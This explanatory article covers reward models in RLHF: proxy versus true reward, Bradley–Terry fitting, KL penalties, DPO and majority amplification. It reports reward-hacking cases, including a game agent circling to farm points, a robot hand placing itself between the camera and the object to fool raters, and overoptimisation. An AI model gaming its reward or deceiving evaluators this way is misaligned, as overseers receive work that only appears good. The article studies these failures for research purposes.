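# Reward models in AI post-training and their limits as stand-ins for real-world reward

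## The true reward and the proxy that stands in for it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how highly people would rate a piece of text. Companies that build chatbots use it to train language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model until its answers score higher. The companies want good answers, but nobody has a formula for a good answer, so they use the score as a substitute.

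A language model assigns probabilities to text and writes by predicting one token after another (tokens are chunks of words). In pretraining, the first stage of its training, developers feed it text from the web, books and code, and adjust it to predict each next token better. They often use 5 to 50 trillion tokens, according to *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on the subject. The result is a very fluent autocomplete. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B, continued the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

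Post-training is all the training after pretraining that developers use to shape how a model behaves. Some of it trains the model to imitate example answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which a learner improves by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions with higher rewards. A thermostat could learn this way if it got a positive reward whenever the room stayed near the target temperature. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt (the text a user types in) and the action is a response. The policy, written π(y | x), is the probability the model gives to each possible response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average reward r(x, y) across many prompts.

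A thermostat's reward can be written in one line, but a definition of "helpful" would not fit on a page, even though most people can recognise a helpful answer. The true reward is how good a response really is by the standard the developer means to serve, and nobody observes it directly. The proxy reward is the measurable score that training optimises in its place. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses three kinds of proxy: trained reward models, hand-written rules (such as a check on format plus a check on correctness), and language models that act as judges. The premise behind all of them, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) puts it, is that raising the average proxy reward should also raise the average true reward if the proxy is good.

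### Three things "true reward" can mean

Researchers who use the same mathematics differ on whose standard the true reward represents. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), it expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, it is a function assumed to capture human preferences. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) had already distinguished what a person instructs from what the person intends, and considered other possible targets, including informed preferences, well-being and values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) observes that the AI literature often confuses these targets, and that a reward function could encode any of them.

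Three senses of "true reward" matter most for reward models. The first is what the developer intends. For example, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes at length the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and the company uses the document in training. The second is what the user approves of on reading the response. The third is what benefits the user later. The first and third coincide in principle when the developer intends the user's later benefit. The second dominates the data because it is the only one a person can report on the spot.

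When a chatbot gives medical advice, users may approve of answers that lack the accuracy the developer intended. Someone who describes a symptom and gets a clear, confident, wrong answer may be pleased with it and come to harm later. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took real questions from an online health platform, had GPT-3 answer them, and asked four physicians to grade the answers. They then showed lay people a mixture of the AI's answers and doctors' answers without saying which was which. Participants called the low-accuracy AI answers valid 87% of the time, against 81% for the doctors' answers. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction at 3.77 for the low-accuracy answers and 3.55 for the doctors', and they were about equally inclined to follow either. These gaps are too small to show that participants preferred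 the low-accuracy answers, but they liked them about as well as the doctors', which is still a problem if user approval stands in for accuracy.

That study used an old model and asked people to imagine being the patient. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found more reassuring results. On a seven-point scale, their 115 participants trusted inaccurate chatbot advice roughly two points less than accurate advice. Still, between 11% and 36% of them, depending on the scenario, judged a piece of inaccurate advice to be accurate. The share was highest for a headache with visual disturbance. (The researchers labelled the advice themselves, and no clinician checked it.) Approval is therefore useful but imperfect evidence of benefit, and a reward model trained on these people's approval would probably penalise much bad advice and reward some of it.

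The loss is hard to repair when a rater scores a response, because the evidence arrives later. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism (bromide poisoning) after following advice on how to cut down on salt. That advice may have looked fine when the user read it.

### Why not write the reward by hand?

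Before anyone trained language models on human judgements, developers usually picked something easy to measure and rewarded that. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard cautionary example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and nothing directly for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent steered into an isolated lagoon, turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

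Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the circling to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Here the small rewards changed which policy was best. The learning had not malfunctioned, because circling was a correct solution to the problem OpenAI had set.

One boat proves little about how common this is. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxies across four simulated tasks, each with a known true reward, and trained agents on them. They sort the flaws into three types:

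- **Misweighting.** The proxy contains the right ingredients in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for hard acceleration.
- **Wrong concept.** The proxy measures something close to the goal, such as average speed in place of average commute time.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy covers only part of the world. A city that monitors congestion on its highways may push the traffic onto local streets.

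The second type produced the most vivid result. On a simulated highway, small models merged cars from the ramp, which slightly slowed everyone else. Larger models stopped the cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but average commute time also rose because the people on the ramp never reached their destinations. The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies but not for the other four, which fits OpenAI's remark that easily measured proxies often work well.

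A hand-written formula for a helpful answer would be exposed to all three flaws at once, over a much wider range of behaviour than highway driving involves. Learning the reward from human judgements avoids having to write the formula, but it moves the difficulty into the judgements and how they are used, where it is harder to see.

### From the true reward to the trained policy

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. It helps to split the first step in two, since a judgement and the record of a judgement are different things. The chain then runs:

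true reward → rater's judgement → recorded comparisons → fitted reward model → optimised policy

Something can go missing at each arrow.

Raters' judgements can differ from the true reward because raters judge only what they can see, in the time they have. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment that used human feedback to train a robotic hand to grasp an object, with raters viewing flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object, which looked the same on screen as reaching for it. Raters also miss problems in text. In another study they describe, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

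It also matters who the raters are and what they have been told. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, describes about 40 contractors, mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The paper acknowledges that these parties can want different things. For example, a customer might like a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people might not want.

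A comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater preferred, but not by how much, and usually not why. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value option A at 1. They value option B at 10 in 40% of cases, and in the other 60% they overlook its merit and value it at 0. B is worth at least 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, four times as much as A, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a system that learns only from wins and losses will favour A.

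Developers fit a reward model to raters' comparisons of responses, usually assuming that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Because the data are finite, many functions can fit them equally well but score other responses differently. Standard methods also treat disagreement between raters as noise, so the model tends to favor the majority's preferences where tastes differ. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that the resulting score "is not human preference itself".

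A policy trained against a reward model optimises a learned score, which equals the true reward plus an error. The error may be small on average over the responses that raters saw, but optimisation searches for high scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because its error is large and positive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that the policy changes as it trains, so it starts to produce responses that were rare or absent in the original data, on which nobody has checked the reward model. With enough optimisation, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Reward models are usually graded by their accuracy on fresh comparisons, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls "a proxy for a proxy". Because of overoptimisation, that accuracy is limited evidence of how well a reward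 model will work in training.

These losses need different remedies. More comparisons help with the third link but do little for the first, because a million lay ratings of medical advice give a very precise estimate only of what lay people approve of. The losses also don't simply add up, since some errors in a proxy can be harmless or even useful in training, as the title *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* suggests.

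### The argument against a complete reward model

One line of criticism holds that part of the gap can never close, however careful the developer. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes a current version of it: developers train a single reward model on the preferences of a limited pool of raters, collected at particular points in time, and then deploy the result to billions of people across cultures whose needs keep changing. Set out in steps, the argument is:

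1. What people prefer in a response differs between regions.
2. What people prefer changes over time.
3. A reward model is one function, which developers fit to a finite sample of judgements that some people gave at some time.
4. Therefore no reward model can fully match the true reward.

The first two premises are ordinary claims about people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points to large cross-national surveys in which values differ between generations and historical contexts, and to studies that follow the same people and find their personality traits shifting across adulthood. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that a rater's preferences can shift even while the rater is labelling a long run of examples. How large these differences are, and whether they concern the things people ask chatbots about, are separate questions.

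The conclusion follows from the listed premises only with two further assumptions. First, the true reward must depend on the preferences that vary. It does if "true reward" means the user's approval, but the case is weaker if it means later benefit, because bromide is poisonous everywhere. Second, the function's inputs must not include whatever varies. The usual reward model r(x, y) takes only a prompt and a response, so it has no information about the user unless the prompt reveals who is asking. A single function that also took in the user's country and the date could score the same response differently in Lagos and Lyon. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of target as the central statistical question, ahead of how to fit a richer model. The target could be an average over people, a value for each subgroup, a value for each person, or some compromise that is robust to their differences.

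A reward model cannot fully match the preferences of people who disagree, and InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If two people disagree on 27 of every 100 comparisons, any single ranking must contradict one of them on each of those 27, so its average agreement with the pair cannot exceed 86.5%. That limit leaves plenty of room for a useful product, and it is less worrying still because some of the disagreement will come from carelessness rather than taste. The InstructGPT paper says that nobody can train a system "aligned to everyone's preferences at once", but it also reports that the training made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did. It measured helpfulness by human approval, so this finding bears more on the second sense of true reward than on the third.

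"Not fully" is therefore a weak claim, since it holds for nearly any model fitted to finite data about people. Gârbacea makes a stronger claim, that the single reward signal is "suboptimal for nearly everyone", and compares it to making one shoe size for all humans. The strength of that comparison depends on how much people's preferences differ, which premises 1 to 3 leave open. "Not well enough to be useful" is stronger still, and it needs a measured gap and a stated use. The use matters because a reward model that misjudges how formal a Japanese reader likes an email to be leaves that reader with a minute of editing, while one that misjudges advice about chest pain can do much more harm.

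## How a reward model is fitted to comparisons and used in training

The training procedure causes part of the gap between a reward model's score and the preferences the score is based on, and the procedure is simple enough to check by hand.

### Collecting the comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe an early version of the recipe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Working at OpenAI, they wanted a model that could summarise Reddit posts. Their starting policy, π_ref (short for "reference"), was a language model they had already trained to imitate summaries written by the posters themselves. For each post, they gathered several summaries from the starting policy, the policy they were currently training and the poster. They showed these in pairs to paid raters, who picked the better summary in each pair. Once they had trained a new policy, they could collect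 comparisons of its summaries and repeat the process. The dataset they released holds 64,832 comparisons.

Developers ask for comparisons partly because people find them easy to make. Someone who cannot write a good sonnet can often tell which of two sonnets is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

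A rater can also rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. Those comparisons overlap heavily, and according to Lambert's RLHF Book, a reward model overfits if developers shuffle them into the dataset as separate evidence. OpenAI instead kept all the comparisons from one prompt together and averaged them.

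Some projects also ask raters how much better the preferred response was, but most discard that answer before training. Meta used it for Llama 2 by requiring a wider gap between the two responses' scores when raters had a stronger preference. Meta dropped this requirement for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

### Turning a language model into a scoring model

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, which it revises through many layers. Its output layer then turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that output layer with one that turns the list into a single number. They usually take this number at the last token of the response because the model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's list can reflect the whole prompt and response.

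The new layer starts with random values, while the rest of the network keeps what it learned about language in earlier training. That earlier training is probably why Stiennon and colleagues could fit a 6.7-billion-parameter network to fewer than 65,000 comparisons. Developers usually train on the comparisons only once, since further passes tend to make the model memorise them.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

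The reward model produces numbers, but the raters supplied only choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects them. For a prompt x and two responses A and B, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B)) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that A wins 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 73% of the time. To go from votes to a gap, take the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(60/40) = 0.41, and if 90% do, it is ln(90/10) = 2.2.

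Training looks for the parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If y_w is the response that the rater preferred and y_l the one the rater rejected, the loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

Suppose the model currently scores A at 1 and B at 0, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being preferred. If a rater prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the rater prefers B, the loss is larger, at −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the response the rater did not choose. A vote for A therefore widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it with a gradient of size 0.73.

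Suppose 100 raters judge this pair and 60 prefer A. Let P be the model's predicted probability that A wins. The 60 votes for A push the gap up with a total force of 60 × (1 − P), and the 40 votes for B push it down with a force of 40 × P. These forces balance when P = 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41. With enough votes on a pair, minimising the loss therefore recovers the share of raters who prefer each response. This method is logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes it.

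In practice nobody asks 100 raters about the same pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public leaderboard that uses the same formula to rank chatbots. The leaderboard had 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot appeared in over 26,000 of them on average. A response in a reward model's dataset typically appears in one. If each response had its own freely adjustable score, fitting a single comparison would drive the gap between the two scores towards infinity, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

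The neural network limits this problem because it computes every score from the same parameters, so similar responses tend to get similar scores. It then has to learn the 60/40 split from many similar pairs, each judged once. Sun and colleagues prove that a network fitted in this way approaches the right preference probabilities as comparisons accumulate, provided the true reward varies smoothly enough with the network's numerical representation of the text. Their guarantee holds on average over responses like those in the dataset, so it does not cover the unfamiliar ones that a policy starts to write during training.

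### Why a score means nothing on its own

Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, because the 100 cancels in the subtraction. In general, the rewards r(x,y) and r(x,y) + f(x) fit the comparisons equally well for any function f that depends only on the prompt x. The comparisons therefore identify only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

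A reward model might score two sonnets 7 and 6, and two answers about chest pain −3 and −4. For each pair, the model predicts a 73% chance that the first response is preferred, because the scores differ by one point. The sonnets are not necessarily better than the medical answers, and both medical answers could be excellent despite their negative scores.

Stiennon and colleagues set a zero point by convention, shifting all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A single shift can't remove offsets that differ from prompt to prompt. These offsets are harmless in training, which compares only responses to the same prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding an offset f(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But the offsets can mislead a developer who uses a fixed cut-off to flag bad answers or compares average scores on two different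 sets of prompts. Raters could determine the offsets by comparing responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues argue can also improve the fit. However, it is not obvious how a rater should compare responses to unrelated prompts, such as a sonnet and advice on chest pain.

The size of the gap between two scores measures how much raters agree. A glaring spelling mistake produces a wide gap because nearly everyone notices it, while a slightly wrong drug dose that most raters miss produces almost none. As with Casper and colleagues' two options, a perfect fit to the comparisons does not prevent this.

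### What the formula assumes about raters

Sun and colleagues set out one account of raters under which the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right. Each response has a fixed true value. Each rater perceives that value plus a personal error, and picks whichever response seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a particular distribution (the Gumbel, a lopsided bell curve), the share of raters who pick A is the logistic function of the gap. If they follow the ordinary bell curve, the result is a close relative, the Thurstone model. The choice of curve matters less than four assumptions that come with the account:

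1. All raters share one reward function. They may misjudge it, but they don't want different things. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite two later results against this, both finding that a single reward function fails to represent people whose preferences conflict.
2. Choices are consistent. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the gaps add up to 0.81, so 69% must prefer A to C. Suppose instead that 60% preferred C to A. No scores could reproduce that circle, and the best fit would give all three the same score, as though the raters had no preferences at all. Disagreement between raters can produce such circles even when each rater is perfectly consistent.
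3. Errors are independent. Independent errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a habit that raters share goes straight into the reward. Stiennon and colleagues found that their trained models wrote longer summaries than people did, and that controlling for length cut the models' lead in raters' preferences by about five percentage points. Longer summaries can also cover more, so it's hard to say how much of this was error.
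4. Preferences don't change over time. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that when they do change, standard methods treat the change as noise and give old comparisons the same weight as new ones. Their alternative makes the reward depend on the date.

The formula is still useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading it as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process", which seems about right. Researchers can also relax it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the quality of a response as a probability distribution instead of a single number, and recovers Bradley–Terry as a special case. The first and fourth assumptions deserve the most suspicion here, because the argument against a complete reward model depends on them.

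### Picking the best of several responses

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

A response counts as excellent here if it would rank in the top 1% of everything the policy writes for that prompt. The chance that at least one of n attempts is excellent is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 15% for 16 attempts and 72% for 128. The reward model must then score an excellent response highest for it to be selected.

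Rafailov and colleagues found that the method performs well but judged it impractical even for moderate n, because the model must generate n responses to every question. In their dialogue experiment, the gains levelled off at 128 responses. Developers can instead generate the extra responses only during training, keep the highest-scoring ones, and train the language model to imitate them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods of this kind.

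### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so, one batch of prompts at a time. Raters preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was trained this way, to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries.

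With nothing to hold it back, the policy would also learn to exploit every flaw in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They maximise

average of r(x,y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence is the average, over responses that the new policy writes, of ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. The number β sets how much the penalty counts. In effect, each response earns its reward minus β times the logarithm of how much more likely it has become. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the deduction is β × ln 10, or 0.23 when β is 0.1. To work this out, developers keep a frozen copy of the starting policy in memory alongside the policy in training and the reward model. PPO usually adds a fourth large model, which estimates how much reward is still to come.

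Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from settling on a single kind of response and to keep it close to the kind of text on which they trained the reward model. The penalty serves the second purpose better. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of training on reasoning problems, explains that this form of the KL divergence penalizes the policy for writing things that the starting policy rarely writes, but does not directly penalize it for dropping things that the starting policy often writes.

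For example, suppose the starting policy answers half of all requests formally and half chattily, and the new policy is always formal. The new policy has doubled the probability of each formal answer, so the KL divergence is ln 2 = 0.69. With β at 0.1, the penalty for losing the chatty half of the repertoire is only 0.07. If the new policy instead always produced a kind of answer that the starting policy gives one time in a million, the penalty would be 0.1 × ln 1,000,000 = 1.38, twenty times as large.

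### What the penalised objective is aiming for

The penalised objective has an exact solution. The derivation, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets it out, takes only a few lines. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The task is to choose a probability π(y) for every response, with the probabilities adding up to 1, so as to maximise

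Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The standard tool for such a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which adds the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1). Differentiating with respect to π(y) and setting the result to zero gives

r(y) − β(ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging,

ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant.

Taking exponentials and restoring the prompt,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

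where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any positive β this optimum is unique, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes, because the objective is strictly concave (it has a single peak).

The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's probability under the starting policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A response that the starting policy would never write therefore stays at zero probability, however high its reward. When β is large, the factors are all close to 1 and the policy changes little. As β shrinks towards zero, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows that with no penalty, the optimal policy gives that response every time.

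Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order, so developers could replace the Bradley–Terry loss with an ordinary classifier. They tested the idea in more than 12,000 experimental runs. They are right about best-of-n selection, where only the order decides which response wins. But under the KL-penalised objective, the sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter, because the formula exponentiates the rewards. For example, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

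Nobody can compute π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Reinforcement learning approaches π* by trial and error, and real training runs stop before reaching it.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to use the same formula without training a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

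The troublesome Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one response's reward from another's. They could therefore write the loss in terms of the policy alone:

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. The policy doesn't generate responses during training, so the method is much simpler and takes less compute. DPO still has a reward, but it is implicit in how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

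The policy may have to move far to represent even a modest preference. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, then with β at 0.1 the implicit reward gap is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5) = 0.14, which predicts that only 53% of raters would prefer the first response. To represent a 60/40 split, the policy has to shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of e^(ln 1.5/0.1), or about 58.

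In Rafailov and colleagues' own tests on Reddit summaries, judged by GPT-4, DPO's output beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Later evidence favours keeping the reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that the two approaches should give the same policy under idealised conditions, then tests this. The experimenters trained a reward model on the same comparisons that they used for DPO. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest, and ran DPO on those pairs. The win rate against human-written summaries rose from 50% to 56% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 55% to 61% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one.

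Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one, so the same data produce better results when used to train a reward model first. The experiment used small models on a single task, with GPT-4o as the judge, but it held the comparison data and training settings fixed, which makes it more informative than most studies comparing the methods. Zhong and colleagues also report that implicit rewards are generally worse than explicit ones at scoring responses.

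DPO has the same problems as reward models. It fits the same Bradley–Terry formula to the same comparisons, so it makes the same four assumptions about raters, and it is designed to reach the same optimal policy.

### How training amplifies a majority

That optimal policy has a consequence that needs no flaw in the reward model at all. Dividing π*(A|x) by π*(B|x) removes Z(x) and leaves

trained odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((r(x,A) − r(x,B))/β).

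If the reward model fits perfectly, the exponential of the gap equals the odds in the raters' votes. So

trained odds = starting odds × (vote odds)^(1/β).

Suppose 90% of raters prefer A. The vote odds are 9 to 1 and the reward gap is 2.2. If the starting policy writes A and B equally often and β is 0.5, the trained odds are 9² = 81 to 1. The policy then writes A about 99% of the time, although only 90% of raters preferred it. The table gives the share of A for other cases, again from an even start.

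| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A starting policy seldom gives two responses equal probability. If it produces A only 10% of the time and β = 1, the trained odds of A are 1/9 × 9 = 1, so the policy splits evenly between the two responses although 90% of raters prefer A. Xiao and colleagues conclude that, even with a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly, the trained policy reproduces the raters' split in general only when β is 1 and the starting policy is even.

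They also checked how uneven starting policies are by having two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of responses to the same prompts. One response was very often far more probable than the other. They suspect length is responsible, since each extra token multiplies the response's probability by a number below 1.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the distortion to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the penalty as only opposing the collapse. The formula is consistent with both explanations, because the penalty introduces the starting odds and the balance between penalty and reward produces the power 1/β.

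Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output, chosen so that the optimum matches the raters' split exactly. In its pure form, the bonus made the smaller model unusable, with a perplexity (which is low for fluent text) above 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard training. A modified version, which applies the bonus only to responses to which the starting policy assigns a reasonably high probability, kept the models usable and brought the policies 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences on the researchers' own measure.

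Whether a model should match the raters' split exactly depends on why they disagreed. If 90% of them picked the correct answer to a factual question and 10% made a mistake, amplifying the majority's preference is a benefit, because a model that matched the split would give the wrong answer a tenth of the time. If the split reflects taste, amplification disadvantages the minority, but matching the split is a poor solution. Suppose users divide 90 to 10, like the raters, and the model picks its response at random in those proportions. The minority would get their preferred response 10% of the time, but the majority would get the response they don't want equally often. On average, each user would get the preferred response with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, whereas a model that always gave the majority's preferred response would satisfy 90% of users. To do better than 90%, the model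 would need some information about which kind of user is asking.

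## Why learned rewards became standard and what forms they take now

Learned rewards spread despite these distortions because the alternatives were worse. In 2020, a developer who wanted a model to write better summaries could train it to imitate human-written summaries or reward it according to a formula. The usual formula was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written reference. Neither method takes into account whether a reader would find the summary good.

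### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often ROUGE and their reward models ranked the same summary higher as their raters did. On summaries from models trained only to imitate, ROUGE matched the raters about 57% of the time. On summaries from a model trained on human feedback, it matched them about 50% of the time, which is chance level, while the reward models matched them 62% of the time. ROUGE became uninformative as the summaries improved, probably because two good summaries of the same post can use quite different words.

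They also optimised each measure with best-of-n selection. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selecting by reward model, and at a much lower level of quality. Enough optimisation against a reward model also made the summaries worse, but only after they had improved much further than with ROUGE.

Further tests give some idea of what the reward model had learned. Raters made small edits to improve a set of summaries, and the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time. A separate group of people preferred the edited version 84% of the time. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, so that it said the wrong person had done something, the model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. It did worse when an edit improved a summary by shortening it, scoring the shorter version higher only 63% of the time, while people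 preferred it 76% of the time. On news articles, which were not in its training data, the model agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, about as often as raters agreed with one another (66.9%).

In an earlier OpenAI project, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were poor. For this project, the researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers, who had defined what a good summary was, agreed with each other 73% of the time. Much of the remaining disagreement therefore seems to come from the task itself.

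Raters who scored summaries from 1 to 7 gave the top score to 45% of those from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, 23% of those written by humans, and 20% of those from a model of the same size trained to imitate the human-written ones. But the human summaries came from Reddit users, who had no particular reason to write them carefully. The comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and the researchers could not afford to spend as much again on high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. The study therefore shows that training with a learned reward works better than imitating Reddit users, but not how it compares with imitating experts at equal cost.

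### InstructGPT

OpenAI then applied the method to almost anything its customers asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes three datasets: about 13,000 prompts with responses for the model to imitate, 33,000 with ranked responses for training the reward model, and 31,000 with no human labels for reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses 85% of the time over those of GPT-3, the pretrained model it started from. They still preferred InstructGPT's responses 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks where the response should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

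A less famous comparison in the same paper better explains why learned rewards caught on. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers attributed this mainly to public datasets concentrating on tasks with answers that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming, which have no answer key, made up about 57%.

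The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in its training data and 69.6% of those made by other raters. The small drop suggests that it had learned more than the quirks of particular people, although both groups came from the same pool of contractors.

An accuracy of 72% is better than it sounds, because the raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, which limits how well any model could predict them. If a share p of raters favours the more popular response in every pair, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.726 when p is about 0.84, so a perfect predictor of the majority would match a further rater 84% of the time. If instead 45% of the pairs are obvious to all raters and the rest split them evenly, the raters would agree about as often, but no predictor could beat 73%. The real mixture lies somewhere between these cases, so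 OpenAI's reward model was at most about 11 points short of the best possible accuracy and may have been very close to it.

### What a separate reward model adds

In the experiments described above, DPO, which fits the policy directly to the comparisons, did worse than training with a reward model. In theory, it should do at least as well, because a reward model contains no information about the raters beyond what was in their comparisons, and the policy adds none when it writes new responses for the reward model to score. Under the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but cannot create any.

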